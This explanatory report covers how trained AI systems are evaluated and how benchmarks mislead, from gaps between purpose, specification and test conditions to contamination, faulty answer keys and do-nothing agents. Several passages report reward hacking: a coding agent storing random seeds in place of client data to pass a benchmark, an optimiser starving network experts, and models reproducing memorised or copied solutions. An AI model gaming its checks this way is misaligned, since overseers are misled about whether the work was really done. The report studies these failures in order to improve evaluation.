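# How to test whether a trained AI system works

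## What it means for a trained system to work

Most systems now called artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots to agents that write software, get their behaviour from training. Programmers write the code that runs the training, which sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the finished system does. The makers of an ordinary program decide beforehand what each part of it will do, but the makers of a trained system choose a goal and a training procedure, then have to test the result to find out what it does. Tests range from a percentage score on a list of exam questions to months of watching a system deal with real customers. People rely on the results when they decide whether to release a system, buy it or switch it off.

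### How training makes a system

Nearly all of these systems use a neural network, a program that performs a long series of arithmetic operations. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or the code number of each short piece of text (token). The network combines these with its own internal numbers, the *weights*, through many layers of multiplication and addition. The surrounding software turns the resulting numbers into a label or a next word. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is meaningless.

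To improve on noise, the developers need a way to score the network's output. The *training objective* is a formula that turns the network's output on an example into a single number, the loss, where lower is better. Language models usually start by learning to predict the next token in existing text. The network gives every possible token a probability, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if *p* is one half and about 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred.

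*Gradient descent* then lowers the loss little by little. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves all the weights a small step that way:

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the average loss on a batch of examples, ∇*L* for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. The program repeats this with another batch each time, often hundreds of thousands of times, without anyone deciding what a particular weight is for.

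A low loss on the training examples might only mean that the network has memorised them. Developers therefore set some data aside, the *held-out test set*, and measure performance on it after training. A good score there is evidence that the network handles new examples from the same source, but much weaker evidence that it handles examples from elsewhere. For example, a network that reads held-out X-rays from one hospital well may do badly on images from another hospital's scanner. The score also becomes weaker evidence if developers repeatedly adjust the system after checking it, because they end up with a system that suits that particular test set.

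A network trained only to predict the next token continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces its own attempts, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more probable. The scorer may be a person, a second network that predicts people's preferences, or a program that runs the attempt and checks the result. Training can push the system towards bad attempts if the scorer consistently rewards them.

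### Why people call these systems grown

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei credits Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei points out that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. He compares developers to gardeners who choose the species, water, sunlight and trellis. Developers set the network's architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the network's internal mechanisms emerge from those choices. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, made much the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that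 a person can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how the plant works.

The second chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they contrast modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that researchers understand modern networks less than a thousandth as well, though they admit they did not calculate that figure.

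The word "grown" fits a trained system's weights, but not the rest of the system. People write the training code, the filters and the instructions that accompany each conversation, and can inspect them. Sean Trott notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that such systems are still human artefacts, the result of research, engineering and product design.

Most of a trained system's behaviour comes from its weights, which have no design document. A reviewer of ordinary software can compare the code with the design and spot a missing step before anything runs. If the code handles all orders below $100 in the same branch, a tester can try a $40 order and reasonably expect a $41 order to go the same way. With a trained system, the tester has no list of branches, so the result for one input is only weak evidence about a similar input. When a test fails, there is usually no faulty line to correct,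 so the developers train the system further and then have a slightly different system to test.

### Verification, validation and the word "functional"

Engineers have long distinguished *verification* from *validation*. Verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it serves the purpose it was wanted for. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right versus building the right product. A bridge that carries the load specified in its contract but doesn't go where people need to cross passes verification and fails validation.

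For trained systems, the second question is usually harder because the *standard* (the written requirements) is often thin. A developer may have little more than a target benchmark score and a page about tone. The *purpose* covers everything the people responsible want from the system in use, including things they never thought to write down.

For someone who depends on it, a system is *functional* if it serves its purpose in the conditions it will meet, does so repeatably, and fails no more often or more badly than its users can tolerate. This definition requires both usefulness and stability, and a system can have one without the other. A customer-service assistant that answers every message with "please contact our staff" is stable but useless. If it instead settled most complaints very well but on some days approved refunds for people who bought nothing, it would be useful, but no shop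 could tolerate the failures. How much failure is tolerable depends on the harm, so a system that recommends drug doses, where an error may kill someone, must fail far less often than one that recommends films, where an error wastes an evening.

### What an evaluator can see

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how a system can pass its tests and still fail its purpose. The paper is about programs written by AI coding agents, but its scheme also applies fairly directly to trained systems. The scheme's six parts are set out below, with the invented example of a shop that wants an AI assistant to handle refunds.

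| Symbol | Part | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Purpose: what the responsible people want | Customers get the refunds due to them, and nobody else gets any |
| *R* | Standard: the written requirements | "Refund faulty goods within 30 days of purchase. Be polite." |
| *W* | The real world in which the system will run | Actual customers, including confused and dishonest ones |
| *M* | The assumed environment: the conditions that testing represents | 2,000 past requests, all in English, all below $100 |
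| *P* | The system itself | The weights, the instructions and the link to the payment software |
| *E* | Evaluator: whatever issues the pass or fail | A script that compares each decision with the one a clerk made |

Development is a loop. The developers, or the agents working for them, revise *P* until

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

That formula omits *I* and *W*. The shop wants to know whether *P* satisfies the purpose *I* in the world *W*, but the evaluator has access to neither *I* nor *W*. It uses *R* as a stand-in for *I* and *M* as a stand-in for *W*, so a pass can mislead in three ways.

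The *requirement gap* is the difference between the purpose and the standard. Some of it comes from omission. For example, the shop's rules contain nothing about asking a manager before paying out a four-figure sum. Krentsel and colleagues add three other causes: ambiguity, conflict and change. "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the network team and another to the billing team. A strict limit on delay may conflict with a rule to encrypt everything if neither has priority. New regulations may also make a previously adequate requirement inadequate.

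The *environment gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those met in use. For example, customers will write to the shop in Spanish or ask about a $3,000 sofa, which the tests may not have covered. The assumptions may concern the system's surroundings, such as workload, timing and outside services, or the test equipment, such as a simplified copy of a payment service that lacks the real service's limit on requests per minute.

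The *checking gap* is the evaluator's failure to catch a violation of the standard even when the assumed conditions hold. The shop's standard requires politeness, but the script compares only decisions, so a correct but rude refusal passes. Krentsel and colleagues call the environment gap the "model gap" and the checking gap the "evaluation gap". This report uses different names to reserve "model" for language models.

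Of the three gaps, only the checking gap lies inside the loop. With *R* and *M* fixed, better checking can in principle close it, ideally through a formal proof that covers every situation *M* allows. Such a proof would not change the other two gaps, because it compares the system with *R* and *M* without testing whether those were the right things to compare it with.

A *false pass* is the acceptance of a system that would fail its purpose in some condition of use. It may cause no trouble, because the condition may never arise or a later safeguard may block the system. Trouble can also follow a sound pass if conditions change after the test. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program for graphics processors that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with less memory, and then crashes.

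When an optimiser revises a system, false passes no longer arise only by chance. Krentsel and colleagues define *reward hacking* as a false pass that occurs because optimisation selected a system whose score benefits from a requirement gap or an environment gap. This requires no intent to deceive. They cite an optimiser that had to balance the load among a large network's "experts", the sub-networks that share its work. It improved its balance score by sending some experts no traffic. The objective didn't require it to send traffic to every expert, and this requirement gap alone explains the result. A search that tries thousands of variants against one fixed evaluator will tend to find such gaps if they exist, and gradient descent and reinforcement learning are both searches of this kind.

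### The store that did not store

The main example in the paper comes from earlier work by some of the same people. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built Jitskit, a set of AI agents that write a complete key-value store from scratch for one particular workload. A key-value store is one of the simplest kinds of database. A client saves a value, such as a user profile or a web page, under a key and later uses that key to retrieve it. In Jitskit, one agent proposes a design and another writes the code. Tests check that the store returns the right values, a benchmark measures its speed, and a further agent turns the results into advice for the next round.

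On one workload from YCSB, a standard benchmark for such databases, the agent made no progress for about twelve rounds, and then its program became roughly six times as fast. A human reviewer found this suspicious, read the code, and discovered a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. YCSB uses synthetic data, generating each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed procedure. The agent's program stored a 16-byte seed for each key, discarded the value, and repeated the procedure whenever the benchmark requested that value. Every byte it returned was correct, so it passed every correctness check.

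The paper's sample specification shows why this helps so much. It has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, so most of the data would have to sit on a much slower disk. The seeds for the same number of keys take up 4 gigabytes and fit in memory. But the system was useless as a database, because it could only return values that anyone with the recipe could have computed without it.

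Krentsel and colleagues find two flaws. The first is a requirement gap, because the specification did not require preserving whatever value a client supplies. Few people would think to write that down, and the researchers admit that they didn't. The second is an environment gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable while real clients can supply any value.

If the team repairs only the standard, by adding the sentence "the store must keep arbitrary client values", the seed trick still passes, because the benchmark still supplies predictable values and the check still compares bytes. If they repair only the benchmark, by filling the values with random bytes that no program can predict, the seed trick fails. But the standard still doesn't require the store to keep clients' data, so the next round of optimisation may find a different way of losing it. For instance, a store could hold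 each value only until the test reads it back. This is plausible, because when Liu and colleagues examined their finished designs, they found one with a buffer that silently overwrites old keys, which a 30-second benchmark had not revealed.

The label "requirement gap" is open to dispute. The sample specification already says that a read returns the last value written, though the sample may be a later version than the one behind the sixfold jump. Read plainly, that rule covers every value, and the seed store breaks it for almost all of them. On this reading, the standard was adequate and the benchmark was at fault. The flaw could also be a checking gap, if the assumed environment allowed any 100-byte value and the tests merely happened to draw predictable ones. Liu and colleagues' remedies mostly change the tests. They add hidden randomness to the values, along with restarts and memory pressure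 that force a store to have the real data somewhere. Sorting flaws into gaps is therefore less clear-cut than Krentsel and colleagues make it look, but their practical advice holds up on any of these readings. They would add the requirement, make the values unpredictable, perhaps have a monitor compare what the store returns with what clients wrote, and release the new version to a small group of users first.

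Another shortcut from the same project shows that whether code is a cheat or a good idea can depend on facts outside the code. On a record of real cache traffic from Meta, the agent's store used each key directly as a position in an array and skipped hashing, which scatters arbitrary keys evenly over the available slots. This was fast, and it worked because the keys in that record happened to be closely packed whole numbers. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, different entries would have landed in the same slot, and the store would have returned wrong data without warning. An auditing agent added a test that scrambled the keys, and in the run that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the version without the shortcut was 17% slower. But they also say that if the users will have closely packed keys, the right response is to put that in the specification and keep the shortcut.

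Jitskit's final stores did well on every measure available before release. They beat the best existing store on all 18 specifications and passed a test suite that made up to 1.07 billion observations of reads after writes in its longest run. The suite had caught a fault that corrupted one read in 225 million. Liu and colleagues then compared the designs with what a production system needs. None of them reclaimed disk space, because a 30-second run doesn't fill the disk. Several would eventually hit a fixed limit and shut down. One discarded new data whenever its search for a free slot ran past 64 places, with a code comment that this "should be extremely rare".

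### Whether anyone can certify the gaps closed

Krentsel and colleagues claim that for systems in an open, changing world, nobody can generally *certify* that the requirement gap or the environment gap is closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the standard permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept, in every situation that matters.

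People can't fully specify what they want from a system by recording their verdict on every possible case, because a list of every relevant case would amount to a complete description of the world. Much of what they want is also tacit, and they can judge a concrete result more easily than state the rule behind the judgement. They discover other wants as they go: a manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until the assistant pays one. The alternative is to use something that predicts people's verdicts, but a predictor learned from past verdicts may match all of them and still mispredict the next one. The networks that replace human raters in reinforcement learning are predictors of this kind, so this problem can affect many trained systems before anyone tests them.

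Reasoning within the assumed environment cannot reveal the environment gap, which is what that environment leaves out. Adding detail produces a larger assumed environment, which may also leave things out. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare, costly or dangerous to try, and others do not exist yet. For example, deployment may change how users behave.

The first half of this claim is nearly true by definition. Krentsel and colleagues define the purpose as something with no authoritative written form, so that any statement of it counts as part of the standard. If the purpose cannot be written down, nobody can certify that a document matches it. But they allow exceptions, which test the claim better than the definition does. If all anyone wants from a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers is the output (*x* + *y*) mod 256, the standard can state that purpose exactly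 and the assumed environment can contain every possible input, so both gaps close for that property. They would open again if heat, timing or power consumption also mattered.

The adder example also applies to a trained network. Somebody could train a small network to add 8-bit numbers, freeze its weights, make sure that the same input always gives the same output, and run it on all 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs. If every answer is right, the network is as well certified as a hand-designed circuit, even if nobody knows what its weights mean. So people can be certain that a system works without understanding its internals, but testing is then the main way to become certain. The testing can be completed only if the inputs are few and a formula gives the right answers.

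A system can have a narrow job in a fixed setting and still not meet those conditions. One example is a network that reads handwritten digits from scanned forms, in images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. There are 256<sup>784</sup> possible images, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. The right answer is the digit the writer meant, and there is no formula for that. The setting would also change if someone bought a different scanner. The owner can do a lot to narrow these gaps, for example by preventing changes to the equipment or sending doubtful images to a clerk, but cannot certify that they are closed. This is typical, because people mostly resort to training when they cannot write down the rule they want the system to follow. The claim of Krentsel and colleagues seems right for most trained systems, but it loses much of its force where people can write down the rule or can at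 least check each answer exactly, as with proofs in formal mathematics.

It is also a claim about certainty, and a system can be functional without certainty. A shop can accept an assistant that mishandles one refund in ten thousand, if the shop knows the rate and can reverse the mistakes. Tests can estimate that rate, assuming that test conditions resemble those in use. The environment gap often makes this a poor assumption, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that tests before release are poor predictors of behaviour in use.

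A second reviewer, human or machine, who works from the same specification and benchmark will find more errors in the system but has no new evidence about what the specification or benchmark left out. Krentsel and colleagues seek that evidence from the people responsible for the system's purpose and from experience in use. They also recommend keeping the inputs for the final evaluation out of development altogether, for the same reason that developers hold back test data in training. Once a system has been optimised against an evaluator, its score partly measures how well it fits that evaluator.

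## How a useless system can pass a benchmark

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its makers choose the tasks, a tester runs the system on them, a program or a person scores each output, and the scores are averaged into one number. Each of these steps can raise the score of a useless system or lower the score of a good one.

SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI systems that write software, is a typical case. Its tasks come from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' programmers later fixed. The system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. A program then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the repair hasn't broken other parts of the code. The system solves a task only if every test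 passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. Many of the original tasks had faults, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The score on this version, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard figure to quote when releasing a model, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### Choosing the tasks

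The makers of a benchmark usually want to measure something broad, such as reasoning or coding ability, but can only test a sample of problems. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. For example, a spelling test with a flawless answer key can still be a poor measure of how well someone writes. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can check a personality test against a direct measurement of personality.

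*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts answering the same questions about each one. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, because the ability ("harmlessness", for example) has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the ability. That figure counts every paper that made an argument, whether or not the argument was good.

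The review's general picture is more trustworthy than its exact percentages, which are partly matters of opinion. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that matter a lot in practice.

Two of the review's examples show how the choice of questions can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still go wrong with larger numbers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, which its makers also present as a probe of informal reasoning. A model needs to read the problem, reason about it and do the sums, and a wrong answer may come from a mistake at any of these steps. Bean and colleagues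 consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable with using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. It is even weaker evidence that a model can check legal arguments.

### Questions the system has already seen

Benchmark makers often take their tasks from public websites, and language model developers train on many of the same sites. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer to a problem it couldn't otherwise have solved, and fail on a new problem of the same kind. Researchers call this *contamination*.

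A model can pass a benchmark by using information about the answers that it memorized in training. OpenAI noticed this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an option called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web software used in the task, had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

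OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its hints, though OpenAI used a further model to check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but not a rate, so its evidence shows that these models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised any model's score.

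Contamination can happen even if developers act in good faith. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep the methods that raise their scores on popular benchmarks, so over time the methods come to suit those benchmarks. This is the same problem as checking a held-out test set too often, but across a whole industry.

### Running the system

A chatbot can take a test made only of questions, but an agent needs somewhere to act, such as a set of files or websites. It also needs a *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and all these parts of the test affect the score.

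OSWorld is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because the real websites they used had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven of the recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks, including some that sent the agent to dead search engines.

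The setting can also make the work too easy. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares how the same agents do on eight tasks in a simulated company created before the tasks were written and in a smaller setting built around each task. The agents did better in the tailored setting on seven of the eight tasks. In the full company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the evidence it needed, against 63 in the tailored setting. When agents did reach the evidence, they passed about equally often (78.4% in the full company, 76.9% in the tailored setting). Tailoring seems to have mostly removed the searching, which takes up a good part of real office work. Eight tasks are too few to say how large this effect usually is.

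Changing the harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, along with the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. The models it retested scored significantly higher. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Two scores for the same benchmark may therefore come from somewhat different tests.

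Sometimes the tested model isn't the one that people get. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The second-place model was an unreleased "experimental chat version", as a note in Meta's announcement mentioned. The released version came 32nd when LMArena later added it.

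Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. The head of its generative AI group, Ahmad Al-Dahle, also denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test sets. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised, and they changed their rules. Meta's explanation does not contradict the complaint. The votes may have measured the experimental version accurately, but a business that downloaded Maverick because of them got a different system.

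### Scoring each output

If a task has one short answer, a program can compare the output with an answer key. About four fifths of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use exact matching of this kind for at least some of their tasks. Longer answers, code and actions need other scoring rules, and any rule can lead to a wrong output being accepted or a correct one being rejected.

| Scoring rule | How wrong work can pass | How correct work can fail |
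|---|---|---|
| The output must equal the stored answer | By a lucky guess | "An hour and three minutes" when the key has "63 minutes" |
| The output must contain the stored answer | "It does not take 63 minutes" | The same answer in other words |
| A language model judges the output | The judge overlooks an error | The judge misreads an unusual but correct answer |
| The code must pass tests | The tests miss the case where it fails | The tests demand a detail that the task never mentioned |
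| The final state of a database must match a stored one | By doing nothing, if nothing should have changed | Another valid solution leaves a different state |

Zhu and colleagues give real examples of most of these. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which totals 53, and the language model grading the answer accepted it.

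In KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, the scorer compares the output of the AI's program with that of a correct program on random inputs. For example, the correct program might compute relu(*x* − 2), which subtracts 2 from a number and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. If all the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0. A program that always returns 0 will then pass no matter how many of these inputs are tested, even though it is wrong for every number above 2.

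Hand-written tests also miss cases. In one SWE-bench task, an AI system must repair a function in the plotting library seaborn so that it can fit a curve to data with missing values. In the test data, every row with a missing value lacks both *x* and *y*. One system's repair removes missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. It passes the test, but fails when a row has an *x* and no *y*. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that incorrect repairs could pass in about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

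Sometimes a benchmark doesn't check whether the system did what it was asked to do. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers migrations, where an agent has to move a whole program from outdated technology to something newer without changing what the program does. Tests of the program's behaviour can't show whether the migration happened, because the old program passes them too. An agent scored only on behaviour can therefore get full marks by copying the old code. *SWE Refactor Bench* first checks that the migration took place, then tests the behaviour. Even these tests can't cover every reason a project might reject code, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench.

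Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found scoring flaws in seven. In 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight agent benchmarks and reported that an agent could get high scores on all of them without doing the tasks. Few benchmark makers measure how often their scorer is wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines five common set-ups and finds no published figure for converting any of their scores into an estimate of ability.

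### Answer keys that reject correct work

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

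The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool use the type labels in Python code. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description left out. For example, one task came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

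The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 in this way, but it exceeds the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

Faults on this scale matter much more when scores are high. A few dozen impossible tasks make little difference when comparing models that score 20% and 40%. But a model at 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and the 82 faulty ones could account for most of these. Higher scores may then depend on guessing or memorizing hidden requirements. Anthropic has since reported a score of 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if its model solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed about 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. The model may have memorized the original fixes or guessed the missing details from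 the style of the surrounding code. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some of the tasks unfair.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In the eight months to July, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. That month, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately, five to a task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task where the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test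 expects two.

Some of these tasks accept incomplete work, rather than reject correct work, because their tests are too weak. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two estimates fall to roughly 25% and 23%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a separate audit found 15–24% of tasks in the whole benchmark to be unsolvable. The similar results are encouraging, although "unsolvable" and "broken" aren't quite the same thing.

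OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and hasn't named a replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's history instead of solving the task. The change raised OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of a rival from Anthropic. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but now labels it "Flawed".

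### Averaging, and the agent that does nothing

τ-bench simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, can look up and change records in a company's database, and has to follow the company's rules. One part of the benchmark is about an airline and another about a shop. The scorer compares the final database with the one that a correct agent would have left behind, and for some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies.

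In some of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the ticket type and refuses. It passes because the database is unchanged, but an agent that does nothing passes for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns immediately, and it scored 38% on the airline part and 6% on the shop part. An agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, had scored 35% on the airline part. The do-nothing agent also gets the same score on every run, which is a problem because τ-bench is also used to test reliability.

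A reader who knows the do-nothing score can correct for it. Let *s* be a system's score and *s*<sub>0</sub> the score for doing nothing. Suppose that the system passes every task that doing nothing passes. Those tasks contribute *s*<sub>0</sub> to its score, so it must have earned the remaining *s* − *s*<sub>0</sub> on the tasks that require some action. These make up 1 − *s*<sub>0</sub> of the benchmark, so the system's success rate on them is

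(*s* − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>).

A score of 60% on the airline part then becomes (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 35%. On the shop part, where a system that does nothing scores 6%, the same 60% becomes about 57%. Teachers use this formula to correct multiple-choice tests for guessing. With four options per question, *s*<sub>0</sub> is 25%, and 60% becomes about 47%.

The assumption behind the correction can easily be false. For the GPT-4o agent, the formula gives about −5%, which can't be a success rate. That agent must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, perhaps by granting requests it should have refused. If a system passes only a fraction *a* of those tasks, its success rate on the rest is

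(*s* − *a* *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>).

With a score of 60% and *a* = ½, that comes to about 66%, nearly twice the simple correction. So the simple correction gives a minimum for the score on tasks that require action, and it gives no credit for sensible refusals, which are part of the job. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately avoids these problems, if the results for each task are available. Making the scorer check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing would be better still.

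Averages can also mislead when a benchmark gives partial credit. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, in which agents had to modify existing applications. The researchers wrote 2,331 hidden criteria for 273 tasks, or about 8.5 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 69.9% of a task's criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 26.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 met 66.1% on average and all of them in 18.3% of the tasks.

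If the criteria were independent, a system that met each one with a probability of 69.9% would complete only about 5% of the tasks. The true figure is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in the harder tasks. Whether the share of criteria met or the share of tasks completed matters more depends on the user. A programmer can finish the job when the system misses one criterion out of eight, but someone who can't program is left with an application that doesn't do what they asked. The test's tasks also come from requests that had given real users trouble, so agents would probably complete a larger share of ordinary requests.

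### Repairs, and what they leave open

The easiest fix is to run a few baseline agents whose correct score is obvious. An agent that does nothing should get about zero, and if it gets 38%, readers need to know. Only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed came with results for any trivial system. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, checks for each task that the reference solution gets full marks and that both the untouched code and a change with no effect get zero. Nearly half the tasks also have other sample solutions, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, and the scorer has to classify all of them correctly.

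The additional samples are important because the simpler checks would have missed most of the faults in SWE-bench. For the diagram tool, the original programmers' fix passes the tests and the old code fails them, yet the tests still reject other correct solutions. The additional samples matter even more in ExpertCrowd-SWE because Pigott selected final tasks that were difficult for current models. Models also fail impossible tasks, so selecting for difficulty tends to collect faulty ones. However, baselines can only reveal problems that somebody thought to check for, and an agent may try many more approaches during training.

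Keeping tasks secret protects them from contamination. Pigott has published 24 tasks and is holding back the other 76. But outsiders can't inspect secret tasks or their answer keys. OpenAI could find the `get_annotation` fault, and others could check its example, because the task and its tests were public. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a company's model over the internet normally means sending the tasks to that company's servers.

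Another option is to generate new tasks or new inputs for each run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends this after an audit of AutoLab, a benchmark in which agents could score on 24 tasks without the intended skill. In 19 of these, the cause was information left within the agent's reach or a weakness in the scoring process, so the paper also recommends isolating the scorer from the agent. Several agents did the exposed tasks properly, but the next model may use the shortcuts instead.

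Test inputs have to be unpredictable as well as new, or a system can still pass by using a shortcut like the one in the key-value store. Random bytes are enough to test a database, but it is much harder to generate a believable customer complaint with an answer that is certain to be right.

The remaining repair is to audit the scorer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* advises benchmark makers to compare the scorer's decisions with human ones, test it on valid alternative solutions and publish how often it rejects correct work. Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the resulting corrections removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every public ranking to come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score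 on a cleaner set of tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes auditing individual scores, using the saved record of the run, the scoring code and repeated runs to check whether a recorded pass can be confirmed.

Audits can miss faults too. Three people reviewed every task in the audit that produced SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty tasks still got through. More reviewers and better tools found those tasks, but reviewers and tools don't always agree. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. An audit also applies only to the version that the auditors saw. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* calls for a new audit whenever somebody changes the tasks, the harness or the scoring rule, and Epoch AI changed its set-up for SWE-bench Verified four times in February and March 2026.

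## Whether work that passes is usable

A careful audit can make a scorer apply its rule correctly, but the people who need the work may still reject what passes because they also care about things the rule leaves out. For example, a change to a program may fix the bug and pass every test, yet be so tangled that nobody wants to maintain it.

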